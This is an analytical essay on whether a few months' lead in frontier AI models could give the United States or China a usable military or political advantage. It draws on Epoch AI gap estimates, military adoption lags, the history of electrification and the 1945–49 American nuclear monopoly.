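# Whether states could exploit a months-long AI advantage before it closes

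## What a short AI lead is and what a state must do to use it

A handful of American companies make the most capable general AI models at any given time, called frontier models, and Chinese companies match them some months later. The American and Chinese governments both want such models for intelligence, cyber operations, planning and weapons. A short AI lead is the months during which one country has an AI capability that its rival has not yet matched. Armed forces often take years to put new technology to use, so it is unclear whether a government could use those months to gain a military or political advantage.

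Writers disagree about whether a lead of months matters. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's "AI czar", put the American lead over China at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". Luisa Rodriguez cites the remark in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* as the logic behind the White House's AI plan, "Winning the Race". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a lead of months could be decisive once AI speeds up its own development. But The Cipher Brief, an American national security outlet, called a lead of three to six months "effectively meaningless from a military standpoint", because armed forces need years to absorb AI and gain a battlefield advantage from it.

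Sacks counted the time between two models, while The Cipher Brief counted the time between a model and its use in the field. Either could be right about the length of time and wrong about whether the lead is useful.

### How long leads last

The usual measure of AI capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research institute Epoch AI calculates from results on more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests). One common measure of a lead is the gap between closed models and open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with enough computing power can run them. Between 1 January and 28 May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months.

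That average depends on a lenient test. For each day in the window, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. An open-weight model counted as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of resamplings of the data. When Epoch required the open-weight model's actual score to be higher, the average rose to six months. The gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in August 2025 and April 2026. An earlier Epoch estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

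The top-ranked model on the index changes faster than that. GPT-4 ranked first for 352 days from March 2023. Seventeen other models then led in turn through June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each. OpenAI's o1 led the longest of these, at 98 days. Epoch AI counts any higher score as a new lead, even if the increase is well within the margin of error, so a stricter rule would moderately lengthen several of these periods.

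Neither figure measures the gap between the United States and China. Epoch AI found in a separate comparison that American companies built every model that led the index from 2023 to the end of 2025. An American model still led in June 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161 and Qwen3.7-Max, from China's Alibaba, scored 153. The seven-week figure therefore describes American firms overtaking one another. It matters to Washington mainly if an agency depends on a single supplier, because a government that can buy from all of these firms loses nothing when Google overtakes OpenAI.

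The open-weight lag is closer to a US-China comparison, since nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, but it still compares two kinds of release. OpenAI and Google publish the weights of some of their models, and Alibaba offers Qwen3.7-Max only through its own service. When Epoch compared the countries directly, with data to about December 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. Epoch counted two models as equal if their scores were within one point of each other, a narrower margin than the one used for the four-month figure. The difference between the seven-month and four-month figures is therefore not evidence of a trend.

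Most later estimates of the gap between US and Chinese AI are around six or seven months. In spring 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which runs its own tests, put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, was about level with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, though closer to the frontier on cyber tasks. According to NDTV, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Late in 2026, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimated six to seven months, and 80,000 Hours estimated six and a half.

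The gap may soon widen. In November 2026 the United States was tightening rules on renting chips to Chinese firms, and American companies were making distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) harder. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* estimated that the gap could grow to as much as nine months if these measures work. This is a trade-press projection, and nobody has measured such a widening yet.

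By contrast, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. China Daily is a state-run newspaper, but the larger problem is that a percentage difference in test scores does not convert into months. Two models can score almost the same on a test that every good model nearly completes and still differ widely on harder work. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 91 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 93 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. But on PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 and Mythos Preview scored 80.

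Unreleased models make all of these figures uncertain. Epoch AI warns that its four-month estimate may be too low, since the leading closed laboratories do not always release their best models and open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that China also operates models that are not publicly available, so the real gap could be smaller or larger than it appears.

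### From a model to a result

The technical lead is the time between one side having an AI capability and its rival having an equal one. A side has a capability once a laboratory in its territory has trained a model with it, even if no soldier or intelligence officer has used the model. The adoption lag is the time between the capability existing and the state's forces or agencies using it in real operations.

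Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that the Pentagon's biggest obstacle is "the gap between prototype and trusted operational use". Among the things missing from that gap he named clean data, secure environments to run the software in, clear authorities, human accountability and integration into systems that nobody designed for this pace. Arranged in order, the steps from a finished model to a result look roughly like this:

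1. Access is the state's legal and practical ability to run the model. The company has to agree to supply it, on terms that both sides accept, and somebody has to provide the computing power.
2. Security approval is the official finding that the software may run on a government network. In the United States this takes the form of an "authority to operate".
3. Integration connects the model to the data, command systems and equipment that it is meant to serve.
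4. Doctrine and training come next. Doctrine is a military's agreed account of how its forces fight. It has to give the model a place, and people have to learn how to work with it and when to distrust it.
5. Political authorisation is the decision of leaders with the legal power to permit an operation. A new kind of operation may first require them to settle who answers for mistakes.
6. Action is the operation itself. The adoption lag ends here.

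Once operations begin, a state must still use the fielded capability for some time before it produces the political or military result the state wants. This interval is the time to effect.

Some of the steps can happen at the same time, and not every use requires all of them. A unit that uses a model to help choose targets needs new doctrine, but an analyst who uses one to summarise intercepted documents hardly does. A country therefore has a different adoption lag for each use, and a single figure such as "years" doesn't show how widely the lags vary.

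Integrating a model into military operations is hard. Captain Kyle Dotterrer, an Army research scientist writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, points out that a model that performs brilliantly in a Virginia data centre is irrelevant to operations if it cannot run on the hardware in the field. Ships, aircraft and forward bases may have a poor connection or none, and an enemy will try to cut any connection they have. For example, The Cipher Brief reports that OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon provides its models only through the cloud, which rules out building them into weapons or sensors.

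People are also a bottleneck. Dotterrer argues that algorithmic ideas spread between countries within months, while the skill of fitting a general model to a particular military problem stays with those who have it. The Army trains officers for this work but promotes them less often than their peers, because the four-year programme makes them miss the posts on which promotion depends. Rules that speed up the delivery of new models, such as the Pentagon's thirty-day target, don't address this promotion problem.

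### The arithmetic of a fielded lead

The fielded lead is the time during which one side uses a capability in operations and its rival does not. None of the writers above offers a formula for it. The formula below follows from the definitions, and the lags in the examples are invented.

Count in months from the day on which the leader's laboratory has the capability. The leader's forces start to use it after their own adoption lag. The rival's laboratory has an equal capability once the technical lead has run out, and the rival's forces start to use it one adoption lag after that. The fielded lead is the difference between the two starting dates:

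fielded lead = technical lead + rival's adoption lag − own adoption lag

The lead is usable only if the fielded lead exceeds the time to effect. With a technical lead of four months, three pairs of lags give very different results:

| Own adoption lag | Rival's adoption lag | Leader starts using it | Rival starts using it | Fielded lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 18 months | month 18 | month 22 | 4 months |
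| 3 months | 18 months | month 3 | month 22 | 19 months |
| 18 months | 6 months | month 18 | month 10 | −8 months |

If both states are slow to field a capability, the leader still gets its full four months, but they begin a year and a half later. If the leader is quick and its rival is slow, the leader's advantage lasts almost five times as long as its technical lead. If the leader is slow and its rival is quick, the rival fields the capability eight months before the leader.

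A long adoption lag therefore does not by itself cancel a lead. The Cipher Brief's conclusion follows only if the rival adopts AI faster. The article claims that China can put its technology firms to work for its military "tomorrow", while the United States "has to pass a bill first", but that comparison needs evidence of its own. Dotterrer, drawing on Shannon Vaughn of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, describes China's institutions as purpose-built to shorten the path from commercial technique to military use. Showing that they do so would require a record of what the Chinese armed forces fielded and when.

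This also changes the significance of Sacks's remark. An extra month of technical lead adds a month of fielded lead, but so does cutting a month from one's own adoption lag, where there are usually more months to save. A force that halves an 18-month lag gains nine months, which equals the highest recent estimate of the entire American lead. Dotterrer reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. Because ideas spread so quickly, he expects the nation that fields them fastest to win.

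Nobody knows in advance how long the lag between developing a capability and fielding it will be, which may be the biggest difficulty for a government that hopes to use a lead. Suppose the leader knows its own lag is 18 months but can only estimate the rival's at 12 to 24. With a technical lead of four months, its fielded lead could be anywhere from minus 2 to 10 months. If the leader's own lag is just as uncertain, the range is minus 8 to 16. The government would have to commit to an operation before it knew whether it had ten months, two months or no lead. Spying on the rival might narrow the range, though armed forces work hard to hide what they have in service.

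The time to effect also varies widely with the goal. Copying files from a foreign network might take days or weeks. Wearing down an army takes far longer, as does forcing a concession from a government, which has to feel or fear the effect and then decide to give in. A fielded lead of four months could therefore be ample for an intelligence agency but of little use to an army.

For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China would be far enough, and none had a clear answer. She was writing about how much the United States could safely slow AI development, which is a different decision from whether to use a lead. For a state that wants to use its lead, the formula requires a technical lead longer than the time to effect plus the state's own adoption lag minus the rival's. If the lags are equal and the operation needs six months,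 a technical lead of seven months is just enough. If the leader needs 18 months to adopt and the rival six, the same operation requires a technical lead of more than 18 months. The largest gap between American and Chinese models that Epoch AI found was 14 months.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

The formula tracks one capability from the laboratory to the field but leaves out progress made in the meantime. On Epoch's index, 17 models took first place between February 2024 and June 2026, or about eleven every 18 months. At that rate, a force that needed 18 months to field each model would be using one that many others had since overtaken. A rival that started later could skip a generation and field a better model.

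A lot depends on whether a state has to go through the full adoption process only once. If networks, approvals and training carry over from one model to the next, the second model may take weeks where the first took a year and a half, and the side that began early keeps renewing its advantage. If each model has to go through the whole process, the delay recurs. Dotterrer worries about the latter case, writing that every week a model spends in testing is a week in which the capability spreads to adversaries who may be better at using it.

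The technical lead also depends on how much the follower learns from the leader. ChinaTalk calls this learning "drafting", after the cyclist who saves energy by riding behind another. It includes distillation, the reuse of savings that American laboratories have already proven, and the theft of secrets or model weights. ChinaTalk estimates that without drafting, China would be 13 to 14 months behind, about twice the present gap. How much of the effect comes from distillation is disputed. *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that US agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but analysts do not regard this as the only explanation for the companies' progress.

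In the extreme case, theft of the weights would cut the remaining technical lead to almost nothing, and the fielded lead would then depend only on which side adopts faster. Secrecy could lengthen the technical lead. ChinaTalk suggests that if American laboratories held back each model for an extra six months, Chinese laboratories might lose roughly six months of fresh models to learn from. A government with early access to an unreleased model might therefore keep its technical lead for longer than the published figures indicate. If AI began to speed up its own development, the lead could also grow while the leader's forces were still adopting the technology.

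A rival also may not need an equally good model. Estes told The Cipher Brief that once models are "good enough" for a task, the advantage comes from deploying them quickly, having operational data and being willing to use AI in real work. If last year's model can already sort satellite images well enough, and the rival has last year's model, the leading state has no technical lead on that task, even if its newest model scores higher on the index.

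Finally, the formula measures when a state first uses a model but not how widely, so one team with the model counts as much as an entire army with it. Running models for many users takes a lot of computing power, and 80,000 Hours puts the American supply at roughly 16 times China's. Two countries could field equal models in the same month and still differ greatly in how many analysts, planners and cyber operators could use them at once. The difference would matter less on a ship under radio silence, which has only the computers on board.

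## Electricity and other technologies that took decades to spread

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that countries become powerful much more by using new technologies widely than by inventing them first. If he is right, a lead of a few months in building AI models should count for little. But his evidence comes from economic changes that took decades, and a government may not need to change its whole economy to use a short lead.

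### Why wide use matters

Ding's theory, set out in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), concerns general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer. These technologies keep improving, come to be used across most of an economy, and deliver their full benefits only when other technologies and ways of working change to suit them. Economists call the spread of a technology among its potential users diffusion. Ding offered a rough test for a general-purpose technology in The New Bazaar's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024): advances in AI could transform the electric vehicle industry, but better electric vehicles would do little for AI.

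A general-purpose technology raises productivity in many industries at once. A country that uses one to raise its productivity faster than its rivals for decades becomes the leading economy and can convert its wealth into military strength. *The Rise and Fall of Technological Leadership* (Ding 2024) proposes this to replace the standard explanation of how technology makes countries powerful, which is that a country rises by monopolising innovation in a new, fast-growing industry. Ding objects that one industry is usually too small to raise the productivity of a whole economy.

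France produced many of the major inventions of the First Industrial Revolution, but Britain had more mechanics and machinists who could put iron machinery to work in ordinary firms. Between 1870 and 1914 Germany led in chemistry, and the best American chemistry students went there for their doctorates, but it was the United States that overtook Britain as the leading economy. Ding told Schneider and Hauser in *GPTs and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* (2023) that the cause was interchangeable manufacturing, the production of standardised parts, which spread from sewing machines to bicycles and many other goods.

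Japan is Ding's main example of a country that dominated new industries but failed to overtake its rival, the United States. In the 1980s, American policymakers feared that Japan's strength in consumer electronics and semiconductors would make it the leading economic power, as Wellisz recalls in *Tomorrow's Electricity* (2024), a review of Ding's book. Japan reached about 90 percent of American productivity, then stalled in the 1990s. Ding argues that it fell short because American firms took up computers much more widely, especially in services.

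In his account, "skill infrastructure" allows a technology to spread. This is the education and training that give large numbers of engineers the skills to apply it. In Britain it included night lectures at mechanics' institutes. In the United States it included the land-grant universities, which trained mechanical engineers all over the country, and later computer science degrees. Such training turns the know-how of a few pioneers into standard methods that an average engineer in an average firm can follow.

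Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, accept much of the historical argument but doubt that it can guide policy. Daniel Drezner points out that historians can recognise a general-purpose technology afterwards, while governments have to guess. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen add that Ding does not specify in advance which kinds of training work, so a system might be called effective just because the technology happened to spread. Ding concedes that he gives no precise recipe. David Kang offers a simpler explanation for Japan's failure to match the American economy, which is that its population was far too small. Ding replies that the challenge was real, since Japan's economy reached 71 percent of the size of America's in the early 1990s.

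### Electricity in factories

The technologies behind electric power came from different countries. Werner von Siemens built a dynamo, a machine that turns motion into current, in Berlin in 1866. Zénobe Gramme, a Belgian working in Paris, produced a version fit for industry in 1871. Charles Parsons developed the steam turbine generator in Britain in 1884, and engineers in several countries had working transformers by 1886.

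American factories were slow to adopt electricity. Electric motors supplied just under 5 percent of the horsepower installed in American manufacturing in 1899 and 55 percent in 1919, according to *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe 2021). The large gain in productivity came in the 1920s, about half a century after Gramme's dynamo.

Much of the delay came from factory layout. A single steam engine drove every machine through shafts and belts. At first, owners replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved little energy. The gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the work. That required better machine tools, as well as utilities that could supply power from central stations.

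Adoption alone does not explain the large gains the United States made from electricity. German manufacturers electrified at a similar rate, from 20 percent of horsepower in 1907 to 76 percent in 1933, but remained less productive because they used the new systems less efficiently. Ding and Dafoe also cite a study of five countries in which Ristuccia and Solomou question whether electrification raised productivity in general, but Ding and Dafoe prefer newer research based on patents, which found that it did.

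By Ding's own account, the United States had become the leading economy by 1914 through interchangeable manufacturing, not electricity. Electricity is therefore good evidence that a general-purpose technology takes decades to produce its economic benefits, but weaker evidence that the country that spreads it best overtakes its rivals.

### Electricity in armed forces

Ding and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford, extended the theory from economies to armed forces. They argue that a general-purpose technology changes military power through many separate uses and through the factories that supply the forces, and that both effects arrive late.

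Armed forces adopted electricity gradually, in one application after another. The French used searchlights to watch the Prussians during the siege of Paris in 1870–71, and telegraphs helped Prussia mobilise quickly in the same war. Navies began to fire guns electrically, and later controlled all of a ship's heavy guns from one position, which made the dreadnought battleship effective at long range. Radio let admirals coordinate fleets, though enemies could intercept their messages. Radar followed in the 1940s. Electrified factories also made mass production possible, and American industry built more than 250,000 aircraft during the Second World War.

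Almost nobody foresaw which uses of electricity would matter. Magazines predicted electric death rays. Bradley Fiske, a naval officer who did more than most to bring electricity into the US Navy, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". A state with a few months' lead in AI would have little time to recover from a similar mistake.

To measure the delay, Ding and Dafoe traced when forces first had a capability, when they first used it in war and when its use became widespread:

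| Use of electricity | First military capability | First use in war | Widespread adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio in navies | 1900, British fleet | 1904–05, Russo-Japanese War | 1914, Royal Navy |
| Radio in aircraft | 1916–18 | First World War, with little effect | 1938, German air force |
| Electric firing of naval guns | Early 1870s, Royal Navy | First World War | 1914, half the British battle fleet |
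| Electrically powered army guns | 1950s, United States | 1960s, Vietnam War | 1960s, United States |

The lag depends heavily on which use one picks. Armies had relied on the telegraph for decades before anyone built an electrically powered machine gun, so the last row is a poor guide to how quickly they took up electricity. The lag also depends on which stage of adoption one measures to. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888. The British fleet had radio 12 years later, navies used it in war after 16 years, and the Royal Navy had a patchy global network after 26.

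Concern about status caused part of this delay. The US Navy could have adopted radio in 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship. Skilled people were also scarce. Before the First World War, an electrician-sergeant in the US Army earned about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100, according to *Engines of power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2023).

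The published version focuses more on which states gained. Some scholars, including Drezner and Michael Horowitz, had suggested that commercial technologies spread quickly and narrow the gap between strong and weak militaries. Ding and Dafoe argue that electricity could widen it, because armed forces needed a strong civilian electrical industry. Russia, unlike Britain, lacked one. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had 25 telephones and a few Morse machines. The Germans intercepted Russian marching orders, won the battle and took 100,000 prisoners.

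Russia was poor and badly organised in many ways, so its weak electrical industry may not be the cause. To check this, Ding and Dafoe looked at submarines, which few civilian industries used. Russia came much closer to Britain in this technology. It had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, and the best of them matched foreign designs. The comparison supports their explanation, but it involves only two countries and two technologies, and they acknowledge that a single case provides limited evidence.

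In 1904 Russian forces jammed Japanese radio, the first use of electronic warfare, even though Russia had hardly any electrical industry. This episode gets little weight in the broad theory. Russia still lost the war, but the jamming shows that a force can be early with one narrow use of a technology and decades behind in general.

In a 2021 preprint, Ding and Dafoe count from the deep learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s and conclude that, if AI follows electricity's timetable, its largest military effects might not come until around the 2050s. They add that adoption may be getting faster in general. Their figures for naval radio give much earlier dates. Getting radio into a fleet took 12 years, which for AI would end in the mid-2020s, and their 26-year figure would end in the late 2030s. The 2050s estimate is for armed forces as a whole and doesn't predict when an agency will first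 use a model in an operation.

### What it takes to adopt an innovation

Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that whether a military adopts an innovation depends on whether it has the money and organisational flexibility to do so, which he calls adoption capacity. The two variables are financial intensity and organisational capital. Financial intensity is the innovation's cost per unit, which tends to be lower if civilian firms already make the underlying technology. Organisational capital is a military's ability to change how it works. Horowitz expects more of it in younger organisations that spend heavily on research and define their main task broadly.

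Rich militaries adopt an expensive innovation and stay ahead if it fits their existing habits. But if it requires deep changes in who holds status and how forces fight, the leading military may be the one that fails to adopt it, because it has the most invested in the old way.

Aircraft carriers were hard both to use well and to copy. Horowitz (2018) recounts in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* that the Royal Navy invented the carrier in 1918 but, as the world's best navy at fighting with battleships, saw it mainly as a base for aircraft that would spot targets for its battleships. Britain lost its advantage to the American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in battleships and transformed naval warfare by using carriers as mobile airfields. The Soviet Union tried for decades to copy the carrier and failed, and in 2018, after two decades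 of work, China was only starting to become competent.

Horowitz therefore separates a technological breakthrough from a military innovation, which is a significant change in how a force organises itself and fights. A state can even gain an advantage in the field without a technical lead. In 1940 Germany, France and Britain all had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft. Germany had spent years developing a new doctrine for using them together, but once it attacked, it defeated France in six weeks, far less time than any recent estimate of the American lead in AI.

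He argued in 2018 that whether being first with AI would bring a lasting advantage depends on where the useful technology comes from. If militaries use much the same algorithms as civilian firms, profit-seeking companies in many countries will copy each advance, and the first mover's advantage will be short. Open publication speeds up the copying. If the most important uses have no civilian equivalent, such as software that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed, rivals must steal or reinvent the technology, and the first mover could keep a substantial lead. Very high computing costs would also prolong the lead, because only the richest countries and companies could afford them.

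Horowitz was writing about narrow AI, systems built for a single task. The general models of 2026 fit parts of both scenarios. Companies build them for civilian customers, and others match them within months. But militaries supply the secret data, link the models to weapons and sensors, and protect them against jamming and deception. A rival cannot get any of this by downloading an open-weight model. The first mover's advantage in the complete system could therefore last longer than its advantage in the model itself, which should be brief.

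Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli make a stronger case for lasting advantages in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019). They argue that weapons are much harder to copy than they were a century ago because they have become so complex. Imperial Germany matched the British dreadnought within a few years, while China struggled to match the American F-22 stealth fighter despite having far more access to foreign technology, including through cyber espionage. Much of the knowledge needed to build modern weapons is held by experienced engineers and the organisations they work in, so a country cannot copy them from blueprints alone.

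If this applies to military AI, a rival with an equally good model may still need years to build an equally good system around it, so the lead in fielded systems would last longer than the gap between models implies. The argument applies poorly to the model alone, which a rival can steal. Horowitz also warns that stealth is an outlier, harder to copy than almost any other military technology of the past few centuries. Some uses of AI, such as an agency searching documents with a chatbot, also involve simpler systems than a fighter.

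### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, apply the lesson of electricity to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption by people and organisations. Better models directly speed up only the first. Organisations change slowly, and where mistakes are dangerous, regulation and caution slow them further. One of their examples is a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, which looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in real use. They expect AI to transform economies over decades.

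Scott Alexander replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that people are already adopting AI faster than this. Doctors and lawyers, whose cautious professions should be slow to adopt it, took up chatbots within a few years, often without waiting for their institutions' approval. This is a good objection to the claim that all adoption takes decades, but it is weaker for classified work, because an intelligence analyst cannot paste intercepted messages into a public chatbot and has to wait for an approved system.

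A more radical objection is that AI can help improve AI, which electricity could not do for itself. Ding told The New Bazaar that this view was reasonable, but people would still have to deploy and monitor the systems, and organisations would still have to adapt. His answer concerns how AI spreads through an economy and doesn't address how long a technical lead would last.

Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their argument because they say it involves classified capabilities and needs separate analysis. So even if they are right about the economy, their essay doesn't establish whether an armed force could use a months-long lead.

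### From decades of growth to a window of months

Ding (2023) drew a similar limit in his testimony to a Senate committee, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*. He said that his argument was about economic growth and had "less bearing on other channels" through which AI could affect national security. He added that it may be right to put innovation first for military power.

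The theory implies that a short lead matters little for economic power. If a technology takes 40 years to transform an economy, a head start of seven months is about 1.5 percent of that time. A country that adopted the technology in 36 years would gain far more than one that invented it seven months early. A government that hopes to become the leading economic power should therefore worry mostly about its engineers and firms.

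The conclusion that a lead of months has no military or political value rests on further assumptions. The most important is that the benefit requires wide adoption, which is true of equipping an army but often false in intelligence. Early in 1917 British codebreakers read a telegram in which Arthur Zimmermann, the German foreign minister, proposed an alliance with Mexico against the United States. Britain passed it to Washington, and the United States declared war on Germany less than three months after the interception. German submarine attacks were another major cause, but a small group of specialists had influenced one of the most important decisions of the war without waiting for the rest of the British forces to modernise.

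Even this case partly supports Ding. Britain had been working on German codes since 1914, and Ding and Dafoe note that its signals intelligence drew on the best electrical engineers in the country. The effect came quickly because the preparation had already happened.

AI should need less rebuilding than electricity did, contrary to another assumption behind the comparison. A factory owner had to replace shafts, buy motors and wait for a power station. Many government offices already have computers and networks, and a new model can run on them once it has approval. That should shorten the physical part of the delay, but people who stand to lose authority could still hold up adoption, as they did for years with radio in the US Navy even though the equipment was available.

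The last assumption is that slow adoption hurts the leader more than its rival. If it delays both sides equally, the leader still gains a lead in deployed technology, only later. Ding and Dafoe's evidence from Britain and Russia suggests otherwise, since electricity spread slowly and the country with the stronger industry kept its advantage for years.

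## The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945 and dropped one on Hiroshima three weeks later. Air crews had trained for the mission while scientists were still building the weapon, so the adoption lag was far shorter than it had been for naval radio. No other country had the bomb until the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. American leaders knew before then that the Soviet Union was trying to build a bomb, but they neither attacked it nor threatened to attack unless it stopped.

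The technical lead lasted 49 months, about seven times the average gap that Epoch AI measured between American and Chinese models. If a state could do little with a lead that long, a lead of months looks useless, though how far the comparison holds depends on why the United States held back.

### A small stockpile

For most of the monopoly the United States had very few bombs. The historian David Alan Rosenberg published figures for the early stockpile in 1982, and yearly totals from the Department of Energy continue them to 1950:

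| Year | Weapons | Total explosive yield (megatons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 |

Even these totals overstate what the country could have dropped at short notice. In April 1947 the stockpile probably held parts for about seven bombs, none fully assembled. According to Rosenberg, it took 39 men more than two days to put one together. The early bombs were so heavy that only the largest bombers could carry them, according to *The Early War Plans* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. Through 1948 the air force had about 30 B-29s modified to carry atomic bombs, all in one bomb group in New Mexico.

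In September 1945, when the United States had enough fissile material for one or two bombs, the Army Air Forces asked for at least 123 and ideally 466, according to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog. The stockpile passed 123 in 1949, the year the monopoly ended, and 466 in 1952. The United States took about as long to build a useful number of bombs as the Soviet Union took to build its first.

The armed forces also did not control the atomic bombs. According to a staff study in Foreign Relations of the United States (1952), the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a civilian commission ownership of all fissionable material, and the commission handed over weapons only on the president's order. Truman liked this arrangement. CrimeReads recounts that when David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, assured him that it had no desire to use the bomb, Truman replied that this was why he believed in a civilian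 commission. In July 1948, while the Soviet Union was blockading West Berlin, he refused to transfer custody of the bombs to the military.

Few people knew how many bombs the United States had. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) quotes a 1949 speech by Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. He complained that only the Atomic Energy Commission's members, senior officers and a few others knew whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred.

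### What the bombs could do in a war

American war plans treated the bomb as a more powerful way of doing what bombers had done to Germany and Japan. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes how planners revised them. Pincher, drafted in the spring of 1946, called for a quick atomic offensive from bases in Britain, Egypt and India while the United States mobilised for an invasion that the bombing might make unnecessary. Broiler, in 1947, kept the offensive but assumed much smaller forces. For Crankshaft, in 1948, the planners considered attacking the population to break its will, but backed away because they did not understand how such attacks would do that. All three plans aimed mainly at Soviet industry.

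Trojan, the war plan in force in early 1949, assumed that Soviet aggression had started the war and called for atomic attacks on 70 urban areas in about 30 days. In May 1949, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, a report by a committee of officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon, concluded that these attacks would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, with especially severe damage to oil refining. They might kill as many as 2.7 million people and could cause another 4 million casualties.

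The committee did not expect the bombing to make the Soviet Union surrender. It thought the bombing would confirm Soviet propaganda for most Soviet citizens and strengthen their will to fight. The Soviet army would still be able to advance quickly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, and would weaken only later, as fuel and equipment ran short.

Even for this result, the committee had to assume that every bomb would reach its target. The intelligence behind the result also left out the bomb's effects on Soviet campaigns, because nobody had told the officers who forecast those campaigns when, or on what scale, the United States might use it.

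The Joint Chiefs of Staff accepted most of the findings but thought such sudden destruction would slow Soviet recovery considerably, and they regarded the psychological conclusions as informed opinion. Harmon's committee still favored an early atomic offensive, which it described as the only way to inflict serious damage quickly, provided that other forces followed it up. But the historian David Holloway notes that the next emergency war plan, Offtackle, included the assumption that an atomic attack on 70 cities would not defeat the Soviet Union.

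How quickly atomic bombing worked therefore depended heavily on the opponent. Japan was already close to defeat and announced its surrender nine days after Hiroshima, although historians still argue over how much the Soviet declaration of war contributed. A war against the Soviet Union would have continued long after the first month of atomic bombing.

The government had not decided in advance when it would use the bomb. In May 1948 Kenneth Royall, the secretary of the Army, asked for a high-level decision on whether the United States intended to use atomic weapons in a war. In September the National Security Council replied in NSC 30 that the military should plan for using atomic weapons, that the president would decide on their use if war came, and that the government should settle nothing further beforehand. The council feared that any public sign of hesitation might provoke a Soviet attack.

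It was not obvious at the time that the president alone should decide whether to use atomic weapons. One State Department official had assumed that the president, the National Security Council and the Joint Chiefs would make the decision, according to *NSC-30, “United States Policy on Atomic Warfare”* from The President and the Bomb. NSC-30 left the choice to Truman but included no policy for using the monopoly before it ended.

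### The case for preventive war

Some people wanted the United States to act before its monopoly ended, through preventive war or an ultimatum. A preventive war is an attack on a rival before it becomes strong enough to be dangerous, and an ultimatum threatens such a war to get the same result without fighting. George Quester's *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000) examines why the United States tried neither. In *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, a review of the book, Blackwell lists the advocates Quester discusses, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, Winston Churchill, the mathematician John von Neumann, the physicist Leo Szilard and General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project.

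The people on Quester's list did not all want the same thing. Perkins, in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, finds that Russell publicly supported a form of preventive war. Russell wanted to prevent a later war in which both sides had the bomb, and Quester believes Russell would have carried out the threat if the Soviet Union had refused to yield. Szilard wrote in 1944, before anyone had a bomb, that it would be imperative to control all deposits of the raw material, by force if necessary. General Curtis LeMay is also on the list, but he distinguished preventive war from striking an enemy who was about to attack.

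The idea reached Truman at the end of 1947. The board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini urged the United States to rethink what counted as aggression, so that its forces could strike before an enemy did serious damage. The Joint Chiefs agreed that the president should consider this and marked the relevant paragraphs for him. Gentile reads the proposal as a turn towards preventive war, though much of its wording would also fit a strike on an enemy already preparing to attack.

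Two of the most prominent public calls for preventive war came after the monopoly had ended. In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the secretary of the Navy, said the United States should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Soon afterwards General Orvil Anderson, the head of the Air War College, recommended preventive war in an interview, and the Air Force chief of staff removed him. Truman rejected the idea in his memoirs, writing that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace."

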